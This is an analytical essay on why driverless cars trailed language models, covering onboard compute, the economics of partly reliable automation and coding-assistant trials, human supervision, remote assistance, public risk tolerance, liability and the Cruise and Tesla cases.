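The largest network in Waymo's 2025 scaling study had 118 million weights, about 1,500 times fewer than GPT-3. Those weights would fill less than 2% of the memory of a Tesla chip. In the simulations, the networks generated 128 possible plans every tenth of a second. At two operations per weight for each token, the largest would need about 4.5 trillion operations a second, or 6% of one Tesla chip's peak rate. This rough count leaves out some of the work, and no chip runs at its peak all the time. Waymo's networks also started from a tidy description of the scene, which a car's perception software has to produce from raw sensor data. Still, it seems the chip could have run a much larger planning network.

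### Whether a stronger computer would have helped

In August 2018, before releasing its new computer, Tesla told investors that a tenfold increase in computing power would allow full autonomy. That October, Piekniewski replied that two ordinary gaming graphics cards could provide the same computing power. Many companies already had that much in their test cars, he wrote, along with expensive laser scanners, "and yet the full autonomy remains elusive".

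He gave no measurements, but his argument works well against Tesla's promise, though less well against the idea that cars needed far larger networks. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, so the failure of a tenfold increase in computing does not show that a thousandfold increase would fail.

A simulator could provide a better test, because the simulation can pause while a network computes. A company could run a network much too large for any car and see whether it crashed less often than the onboard version. If it did, and both networks had learned from the same data, the onboard computer would be part of the problem. If the large network made the same mistakes, a faster chip would not fix them.

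Waymo's scaling study comes closest to such a test. The best driving networks were only about a fiftieth the size of comparable language models, so Baniodeh and colleagues concluded that engineers could improve a car's software by using more data and computing in training, without making the network too slow for the car.

Network size could still become a problem. The best size grew with the amount of training, and a network a fiftieth the size of GPT-3 would have 3.5 billion weights. Those would fit in the memory of Tesla's 2019 chip, but reading them once would take half of the 100 milliseconds, and a network that plans step by step has to read many of them repeatedly. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the networks Waymo tested and assumes a huge amount of training data. Waymo trained ChauffeurNet in 2018 on only about 60 days of driving. With that little data, a much larger network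 would probably have run short of useful examples before it reached the chip's limits.

### Newer chips and smaller copies

Nvidia rates its Thor car chip at about 1,000 trillion operations a second, nearly 14 times the peak of one Tesla chip from 2019. Peak rates don't reflect differences in power and memory speed, so the practical gain may be smaller. Cars also stay on the road for 10 to 20 years, as MIT News pointed out, while data centres can replace their chips much sooner. A car chip designed around today's networks may therefore be poorly suited to later ones.

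Engineers have also learned to make networks run with less computation. Cruise's *AV Compute* compared the computing needs of a driverless car to those of a supercomputer, but with tight limits on power and cost. Cruise stored weights with fewer digits, removed weights that contributed little, and used automatic searches to find faster network designs.

Distillation goes further by training a small network, the student, to copy a large one, the teacher. The teacher can run in a data centre and take as long as it needs on each recorded scene. Suppose a driver in a recording overtook a cyclist. Ordinary imitation teaches the student that overtaking was right. The teacher might give overtaking a 70% probability and waiting behind the cyclist 30%, so the student also learns that waiting was reasonable. Training adjusts the student to reduce

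$$-\sum_i p_{\text{teacher}}(i)\,\ln p_{\text{student}}(i)$$

where $i$ runs over the possible actions. Only the student has to fit in the car. Waymo now uses this method to turn large models into ones its cars can run. A student has less room than its teacher, however, and what it fails to copy may include some of the rare events that matter most.

Repeated sampling improves a small network's predictions by running it many times. Baniodeh and colleagues took networks of three sizes, generated between 8 and 1,024 predictions for each scene, and grouped these into six. With enough samples, a small network could match a larger one. Beyond a certain point, extra samples helped little, and the larger network gave better results for the same amount of computing. For the driving simulations, the researchers mostly chose the plan closest to all the others, with an adjustment for progress along the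 route. This removes the occasional odd plan, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the plans share.

They also suggested that a car could use more computing on difficult scenes. A chatbot can do this by taking longer over a hard question, but a car still has to meet its deadline. Engineers at Cruise found that processing times already varied widely, mainly with the number of objects the car had to track. On a crowded street, the computer may therefore have the least time for additional samples when they would be most useful.

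### How much of the delay it explains

Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020, and the computers available then were evidently good enough for wide, quiet streets. Better chips may have helped it expand to harder cities afterwards, but its data and software improved over the same years, and no public evidence separates their effects from those of the chips.

Computing limits probably explain more of the delay at Tesla, which had to fit its computer into cars it sold to the public. In 2016, the company said all its new cars had the hardware for Level 5, and less than three years later it was replacing their computers. Even with the new computer, Tesla missed Musk's 2020 date for a million driverless cars, so the old computer can't have been the only obstacle.

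Limited onboard computing therefore looks like a minor cause of the delay up to 2020, at least for Waymo, but it does explain why no carmaker could simply copy the methods behind GPT-3. Drones and other machines that have to react at once face the same limit. A robot tidying a kitchen is less constrained, because it can usually stand still for a few seconds while a data centre computes its next action.

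## What a partly reliable system is worth

A stronger onboard computer might have let a self-driving car handle more situations without help, but until it could handle nearly all of them, somebody would still have had to watch every trip. A language model that fails half its programming tasks can still save a programmer time, because checking a short program usually takes less time than writing one. Companies could therefore sell unreliable language models years before they could sell unreliable driverless cars.

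### When an unreliable attempt saves time

Suppose a task takes a person $H$ minutes by hand, and a machine's attempt takes $c$ minutes to request and check. The machine succeeds with probability $p$, and after a failure the person does the task by hand. Trying the machine first takes $c + (1-p)H$ minutes on average. That is less than $H$ when

$$p > \frac{c}{H}$$

If a program takes an hour to write and ten minutes to check, a model has to succeed about 17% of the time to break even. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would save an average of two minutes per program.

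In supervised driving, the driver has to check the system for the whole trip, so $c$ equals $H$ and no success rate is high enough to save time. A failure adds no time either, because the driver takes over as soon as the system fails and doesn't have to start the trip again.

| Success rate | Minutes saved on a one-hour program | Minutes saved on a one-hour supervised drive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4 | 0 |
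| 17% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 44 | 0 |
| 99% | 49 | 0 |
| High enough that nobody need check | nearly 60 | 60 |

Raising the success rate from 50% to 99% saves the programmer another 29 minutes but saves the driver no time. The driver saves the full hour only when the car is reliable enough for driverless operation.

The rule assumes that the check catches every failure and that a failed attempt leaves the person no worse off. It also assumes that people roughly know the success rate, since otherwise they will use the machine on the wrong tasks. Trials of coding assistants suggest that all three assumptions can fail.

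### What the trials of coding assistants found

The earliest of these trials tested the assistant under almost ideal conditions. In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They gave 45 of the programmers, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. Among those who finished, 35 in each group, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a 56% reduction with a wide 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Participants could run twelve automatic tests to see whether their program worked, so checking took very little effort. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

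Later trials studied ordinary work inside companies. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review) each week. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, recent hires and junior staff gained significantly, while longer-serving and senior developers did not. Between 30 and 40% of the engineers never tried the tool.

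METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, then ran a trial that found the opposite (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

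This result contradicts the rule only if we count accepted suggestions as successes. Most of the developers reported making major changes to the AI code they accepted, so an accepted suggestion was often far from a success in the sense the rule requires. They accepted nearly 44% of what the AI produced and spent only about 13% of their time reviewing, cleaning up and waiting for its output, which should have produced a comfortable gain. But the accepted code seems to have saved them very little. Even without that 13%, their work took about 4% longer than a whole task without AI (1.19 × 0.87 ≈ 1.04), although some of that time was spent writing prompts or idle, and the 13% comes from recordings of only 74 tasks.

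The developers also knew their projects extremely well, which made $H$ small, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. A freelancer starting an unfamiliar program has a long task, and the twelve supplied tests make the result easy to check. A maintainer of a million lines of code has a shorter task, but the result is harder to check because a change can break something that no test covers. The rule therefore explains the direction of these results fairly well, including the larger gains for junior staff. However, none of the trials measured $c$ and $H$ for each task, so the explanation was fitted after the fact.

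Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and the rule predicts the largest savings on such tasks. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more of the AI enthusiasts. It thinks the real speedup was probably larger than it measured, which is reasonable, but the size of the difference is unknown.

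Asking people directly does not solve this problem. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. The freelancers studied by Peng and colleagues guessed a gain of 35%, well below the measured one.

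### When people stop checking

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' use of AI tools at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average number of pull requests per developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The paper estimates that AI raised the number by about 46%, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month. This estimate is less secure than one from a randomised trial because developers chose when to start using the tools. The gain from starting to use AI was 44% in projects begun since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, which fits what METR found among maintainers of mature code.

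The company produced more code partly by checking less of it. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, covering 84% of pull requests by the end.

Less checking lowers $c$, so the tools look more productive, but it also lets more errors through. If a check misses a share $q$ of failures and each missed failure later costs $L$ minutes, an attempt pays only when

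$$p > 1 - \frac{H-c}{H+q(L-H)}$$

If the reviewer of the one-hour program misses one failure in 20 during the ten-minute check, and each missed failure takes 100 hours to fix, the success rate needed to save time rises from 17% to 86%. Rare mistakes that take so long to fix can therefore make coding much more like driving, where a system must be highly reliable to be useful.

The evidence so far on whether this has happened is mixed. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure misses many defects. But *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work. There, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from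 Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human review of pull requests written without AI held steady at about 80%. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The steep decline that He and colleagues saw may therefore be unusual.

The amount of finished software has also grown much less than the time saved on coding would suggest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used a sample of more than 100,000 developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. With the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more code changes, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in several of the four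 app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the work that humans still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. If a release takes 40 hours of writing code and 60 hours of other work, a tool that writes the code instantly and perfectly can increase releases by at most 67%. Their data could also reflect a shortage of good ideas or customers. Either way, a partly reliable coding assistant is worth having, but it is worth less to a company than the increase in coding speed suggests.

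### Why driver assistance sells anyway

Carmakers have sold millions of cars with driver assistance, even though it saves no time. This is a counterexample if the rule is meant to predict what people will buy, because the rule measures only time and drivers also pay for comfort. Watching a car steer itself along a motorway for three hours is less tiring than steering it. Some developers in METR's first trial likewise found that working with AI took less effort, and most kept using the tool afterwards, although it had slowed them down.

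Comfort is a weaker reason to buy partial automation than an hour of free time would be, and partial automation hasn't clearly made driving safer. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, examined crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. It found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes. By contrast, IIHS researchers credit automatic emergency braking with cutting rear-end crashes by about half. In that system, the human drives and the machine watches for rare emergencies, rather than the other way around, and a machine can keep watch for hours without getting bored.

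People are bad at supervising a partly reliable system. In a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 20 volunteers drove cars with assistance features for a month. Those whose cars also kept themselves in the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention at the end of the month as at the beginning. The sample was small, but investigators have seen the same failure in crashes. NHTSA found 59 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in which the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those it would have been visible for at least ten. Uber's safety driver in Tempe had also looked away for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Crash reports leave out the times an attentive driver prevented a crash, so they exaggerate how badly people supervise on average.

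Better software can make supervision worse. If the system needs the driver to intervene every 1,000 miles, a typical American driver has to act about once a month and has a reason to stay alert. If it needs intervention every 10,000 miles, nine months may pass without an incident. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the driver misses 2% of the failures in the first case and 20% in the second. Both cars then have one uncaught failure per 50,000 miles, despite the tenfold improvement in the software. In this way, a carmaker could improve its software for years without making the combination of car and driver much safer.

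Code reviewers face a milder version of this problem. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer came to approve roughly twice as many changes without comment, while the number of reviews with comments stayed flat. Unlike a driver, a reviewer can return to the code the next day, and a company can add more tests.

### Remote assistance as partial automation

Driverless companies have a person assist a car remotely only when it sends a request. The car needs that person for moments rather than whole trips, so $c$ can be far smaller than $H$.

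Waymo's staffing figures allow a rough estimate. On 17 February 2026, Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, but not all the cars were on the road at once. At 12.5 miles an hour, the average speed in Waymo's scaling study, people would need 320,000 hours to drive those miles themselves. The agents worked about 11,800 hours a week, so

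$$\frac{c}{H} \approx \frac{70 \times 168}{4{,}000{,}000 / 12.5} \approx 0.04$$

If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour instead, the ratio would be about 0.06. Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took less than two minutes of an agent's time. These figures leave out the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars, but they indicate that remote agents do much less work than drivers would. Other companies may rely on people more heavily. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule.

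The agents' powers are limited too. Futurism reported that they work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that the car can reject their advice. Waymo told Congress that it had never used remote driving on American roads. Some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at two miles an hour, but they had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Outsiders can't easily verify such claims. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies about remote assistance and complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" and widely varying safety practices.

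Remote assistance did not give driverless companies an early product the way easy checking did for coding assistants. Nobody watches the car between requests, so it must already detect most of its own difficulties and stay safe while it waits for an answer. A car that needs help every 200 miles is useful if it signals for help, but if it can't detect such problems, it needs a person in the driver's seat, which raises $c$ back to $H$.

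### How early revenue paid for better models

Sales of a product that people will buy before it is reliable can help fund its improvement. Peng and colleagues asked the freelancers in their study for the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about Copilot's release. The average was $27 among those who had used it and $17 among the others, although the typical participant earned less than $20,000 a year. Copilot still made frequent mistakes in early 2024, but its 1.3 million subscribers would have brought in about $130 million a year at $100 each, the original annual price of an individual plan.

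Customers then spent more as the tools improved. At the company in He and colleagues' study, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $10,000 a year. Each gain in reliability made more tasks worth attempting. The resulting income gave model developers more money for computing and gave investors a reason to lend them more. Users also showed the developers where the models failed.

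A robotaxi company with safety drivers had no comparable income. It could charge fares, but it had to pay for sensors, computers and engineers in addition to the driver that any taxi company pays for. Even if it halved the disengagement rate, it still had to pay the driver. Investors therefore had to fund nearly all the improvement in advance, and some, including Ford and GM, gave up before the cars were ready. Waymo survived largely because Alphabet could afford to keep funding it.

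Revenue can't explain why language models initially pulled ahead. OpenAI built GPT-3 with investors' money, before it had much to sell, and self-driving companies were well funded too. Early sales mattered more later, when each new model cost far more to train than the last. Even with that revenue, model developers continued to depend on outside investment.

Tesla is the main reason not to give revenue too much weight. It sold a partly reliable product and got a great deal of driving data from its customers' cars, yet its driverless mileage is still a tiny fraction of Waymo's. Customers paid for comfort and the promise of a future update. Their money could fund the project, but it couldn't make the remaining technical problems easy, and Tesla could keep selling driver assistance without solving them.

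## Legal and public tolerance of harm by automated vehicles

Tesla could sell driver assistance for years partly because the driver stayed legally responsible for the car. A driverless taxi has no driver to take that responsibility, so its operator has to satisfy regulators, courts and passengers. If these groups kept the cars off the road after the technology was ready, the delay is weak evidence about AI progress, especially for products that need no permit.

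### How safe people say the cars must be

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, measured acceptable risk in South Korea and China without asking anyone to compare the two kinds of car. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks and shopping malls and gave each one, at random, a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents saw a series of death rates, such as one death a year per 10,000 people, and rated each from "never accept" to "fully accept". The analysis covers 549 Koreans and 499 Chinese, whose answers had already appeared in Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*

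The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and found the death rate $f$ that a given share of people would accept. The safety that people implicitly demand is then

$$\text{safety ratio} = \frac{f_{\text{human-driven}}}{f_{\text{self-driving}}}$$

| Road deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept from human-driven cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
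| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |

At the 50% acceptance level, the ratio is 4.5 in Korea and 4.2 in China. Averaged over acceptance levels from 30% to 80%, it is 5.5 in Korea and 4.7 in China. People were less demanding about injuries, with average ratios of 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China.

The last row of the table is a good reason not to take these answers literally. Actual road deaths were over eight times what half the Koreans would accept from human drivers, and about 90 times what half the Chinese would, yet people in both countries keep using cars. The ratio is probably more reliable than the absolute figures, because both groups answered on the same scale. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes corresponds to a ratio of 5.6, so its cars may already meet this standard for injuries, though this has not yet been shown for deaths.

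Americans seem at least as demanding. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 of them how safe a ride would have to be for them to accept it, either in a self-driving car or with a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. The typical respondent also believed that 66% of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated their own driving highly wanted more safety from self-driving cars.

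A further experiment tested whether this inflated self-image causes the high standard for self-driving cars. Half of 1,925 participants first read that most people overrate themselves. They then ranked their own driving lower, at about the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars barely changed. The self-image therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the high standard, or at least a short warning about it doesn't lower that standard.

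Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when a real car is available. Respondents could also move a slider towards perfect safety without giving anything up. But even if the 11% is accurate, it is enough to start a taxi service. In a metropolitan area with four million adults, it would mean 440,000 willing riders, far more than a few hundred cars could carry.

In surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, just after the Uber crash. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that the share fell to 55% in 2022 and jumped to 68% in 2023. In 2025, six in ten were still afraid and only 13% would trust a self-driving car, as Puma reported in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. Waymo's rides grew quickly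 despite this fear, so it did not leave the company short of passengers, but it could still affect politicians and juries.

### Whom people blame

Experiments on blame have produced conflicting results. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one, with no reliable difference between human and machine. When both had, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two studies (786 and 382 people). In the second study, the machine's blame averaged 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when a human was supposed to supervise it. However, in the largest study, with 2,000 people, the gap between human and machine was only 2.6 points.

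Peng Liu, who also led the Chinese survey, found nearly the opposite in experiments described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. Participants read about crashes of partly automated cars. They assigned more blame and thought the victim deserved more compensation when the automation had caused the crash than when the human had. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2024), people blamed the self-driving car more in five of six scenarios and much less in the sixth.

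In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that people expect more of machines than of humans. That would explain why people harshly blame a machine that drives alone, and why they blame a human who fails to supervise a machine that supposedly drives better. It doesn't explain why Awad and Liu disagree about crashes caused by only the human or only the machine.

Rachlinski and Wistrich also tested judges. In one experiment, 518 judges divided the fault between a taxi and a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. Depending on the version, glare from a mirrored building had fooled either a human driver or a self-driving taxi's sensors. The judges read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates, but on average they assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. They also showed bias between human drivers,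 assigning 47% to one named "Bonnie" and 39% to one named "Brad". Bonnie's figure was statistically indistinguishable from the self-driving taxi's.

Other judges set damages for pain and suffering after an identical injury. Their awards averaged $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median award was $100,000 for both taxis, so the difference came from a minority of judges.

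### Who pays after a crash

After an ordinary crash, the injured person usually claims that a driver was negligent, meaning the driver did not take reasonable care, and the driver's insurer pays. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) reports that American courts resolved 5,000 to 12,000 such cases a year after 2000, but fewer than 200 cases a year against vehicle manufacturers, and fewer than 50 a year in the later years.

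Claims against manufacturers fall under product liability, which requires a defect that caused the injury. To prove a design defect, the injured person generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Marchant and Bazzi think this may be too easy to show against a self-driving car. Its sensors detect objects in every direction and in the dark, so after almost any crash a lawyer can argue that better software would have avoided it, even if someone else caused it.

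In December 2017, a motorcyclist collided with one of GM's test cars in San Francisco as the car abandoned a lane change. In their report, the police blamed only the motorcyclist. He sued GM anyway, and GM settled for an undisclosed amount.

Juries may also add punitive damages, which punish a company instead of compensating the victim. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people awarded more in punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. The alarm was supposed to protect its owner, and carmakers have likewise promised that automation will save lives.

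Fewer crashes could still more than make up for harsher courts. A rough comparison with human drivers multiplies three ratios:

$$\text{relative bill} = \text{crashes} \times \text{share of fault} \times \text{award}$$

If courts behaved like the judges in the experiments, each crash would cost a self-driving company about 1.56 times as much as it would cost a human driver (52/43 × 330/256). The company would need 36% fewer crashes than human drivers to pay the same total. Waymo, with 82% fewer injury crashes, would pay about 28% as much as human drivers (0.18 × 1.56). This estimate leaves out punitive damages, and one company would pay a bill that millions of insured drivers now share. Still, it suggests that liability is a much bigger obstacle for cars slightly safer than human drivers than for cars several times safer.

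### Permits, crash reports and federal law

US states decide who may drive on their roads, while NHTSA, a federal agency, sets safety standards for vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards, and driving software doesn't need federal approval before release.

By late 2019, 29 states had passed laws on self-driving cars and governors in 12 had issued orders, according to Marchant and Bazzi. New York required a licensed person in the car and state police supervision of every test. Colorado allowed Level 4 and 5 cars that could obey the law and left liability to the courts. California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

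California requires companies to report a collision within ten days. In June 2021, NHTSA also ordered companies across the country to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and to report the most serious within one day. It extended that deadline to five days in June 2025. These reports help investigators find defects, but they don't include the miles each company drove, so nobody can calculate crash rates from them alone.

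By early 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on self-driving cars. A bill passed the House but failed in the Senate in 2018 over disputes about safety, cybersecurity, forced arbitration and whether federal rules should override state rules.

Federal law mainly obstructed cars without steering wheels, and a company could avoid the problem by choosing another type of car. The older federal standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to sell or operate a car without a steering wheel may need an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 cars a year. A House draft from January 2026 would raise the limit to 90,000. The existing rule obstructed GM, which had designed such cars and in July 2024 shelved one of them, the Origin, citing regulatory uncertainty. Waymo didn't need an exemption because it adapted ordinary cars and kept their steering wheels.

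### The Cruise case

In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and GM's Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, but Cruise lost its permission less than three months later.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor crash. It dragged the woman about 20 feet before stopping again on top of her. She survived with severe injuries.

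Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff meant to rely on the full video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists and its written crash report to NHTSA. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October, but Cruise insisted it had shown the department the full video at the first meeting. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that the staff in those meetings intended to deceive regulators.

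On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to fix their software, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it dismissed nine executives and about a quarter of its staff.

The official penalties were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to the California commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. On 10 December 2024, it announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

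Regulators were only part of the reason Cruise failed. The software failed to recognise that a person was under the car, which nearly any human driver would have realised after hitting her. Cruise then made matters worse by withholding what it knew. It lost a year of growth and most of its credibility because of the suspension, but it had resumed supervised driving in other states before GM gave up on it. Waymo kept its permits and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, so California still tolerated driverless cars in general.

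### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

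The jurors blamed the human more than the machine, as Awad and colleagues' participants did when both had made mistakes. But punitive damages raised Tesla's bill to almost six times its share of the losses, which supports Marchant and Bazzi's warning about juries. This is only one verdict, though, and Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. The verdict also came too late to have delayed the driverless cars that companies had promised for 2020.

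### Disclaimers and lawsuits over text and code

Sellers of text and code products can limit much of their liability by contract. In its terms of use, OpenAI warns that answers may be wrong, offers the service "as is", and caps what it owes a user at the greater of $100 or the past year's fees. Waymo can't limit its liability to a pedestrian this way, because the pedestrian has not agreed to any terms. Errors in text and code also mostly cause financial losses, which product liability generally doesn't cover unless someone is injured or other property is damaged.

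These protections have limits even for conventional software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Delta Air Lines sued over losses of about $500 million, and CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta capped its liability at far less. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

The first rulings on chatbots are mixed. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI's warnings meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, despite the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

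Lawsuits over deaths pose a more serious challenge. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed, treating the app as a product for those claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in part that he had broken its terms of use. If courts consistently treat chatbots as products and disregard such terms in cases of physical harm, developers will face some of the same liability as carmakers.

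The timing of these cases helps explain why chatbots spread faster than robotaxis. OpenAI had well over 100 million weekly users before any court had ruled on its legal duties to them. A robotaxi company could face a claim for a death on its first day of service, but early chatbot mistakes seldom injured anyone, so OpenAI could release its product first and face lawsuits later.

### Arizona as a test of the legal explanation

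Arizona helps separate the effects of law from those of technology because it removed most legal barriers early. Governor Doug Ducey told state agencies to support self-driving tests in August 2015. In March 2018 he explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside, provided the company certified that they could obey traffic law and stop safely if the system failed. Companies didn't need to pass a state driving test or go through a long approval process.

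Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, 31 months later. Marchant and Bazzi noted early that year that it still kept a person in the driver's seat of most of its cars. The pandemic explains some of the wait, but two years had already passed when Waymo suspended its service that March. No other company opened a driverless service to the public in Arizona during that time, although others could have used the same permission, so a lack of permits can't explain the delay.

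Arizona had not removed liability, though, and Marchant and Bazzi call manufacturers' concerns about it one of the greatest roadblocks to deployment. Some commentators go further and argue that Waymo had essentially solved driving by the early 2020s and that lawsuits are the main reason the cars are not everywhere. Fear of lawsuits could have persuaded Waymo to keep its safety drivers longer. But after its evidence that the cars were safe had improved, Waymo removed the drivers without any special protection from lawsuits, and then expanded to several other states where it could also be sued. Safer cars also reduce the expected cost of lawsuits. Liability therefore probably raised the level of safety Waymo wanted before it launched, but Waymo still had to build a car that safe.

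Permit requirements somewhat delayed driverless services in California. Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and waited about eight months for approval. It then kept its waiting list for another ten months, so its own caution or lack of cars delayed open access for longer than that application did.

New York required a licensed person in the car, which would have excluded even a perfect driverless taxi. But Christiano's bet needed only ten cities, and many states already allowed driverless cars, so New York's law can't explain why he lost.

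## Medical imaging as a second test case

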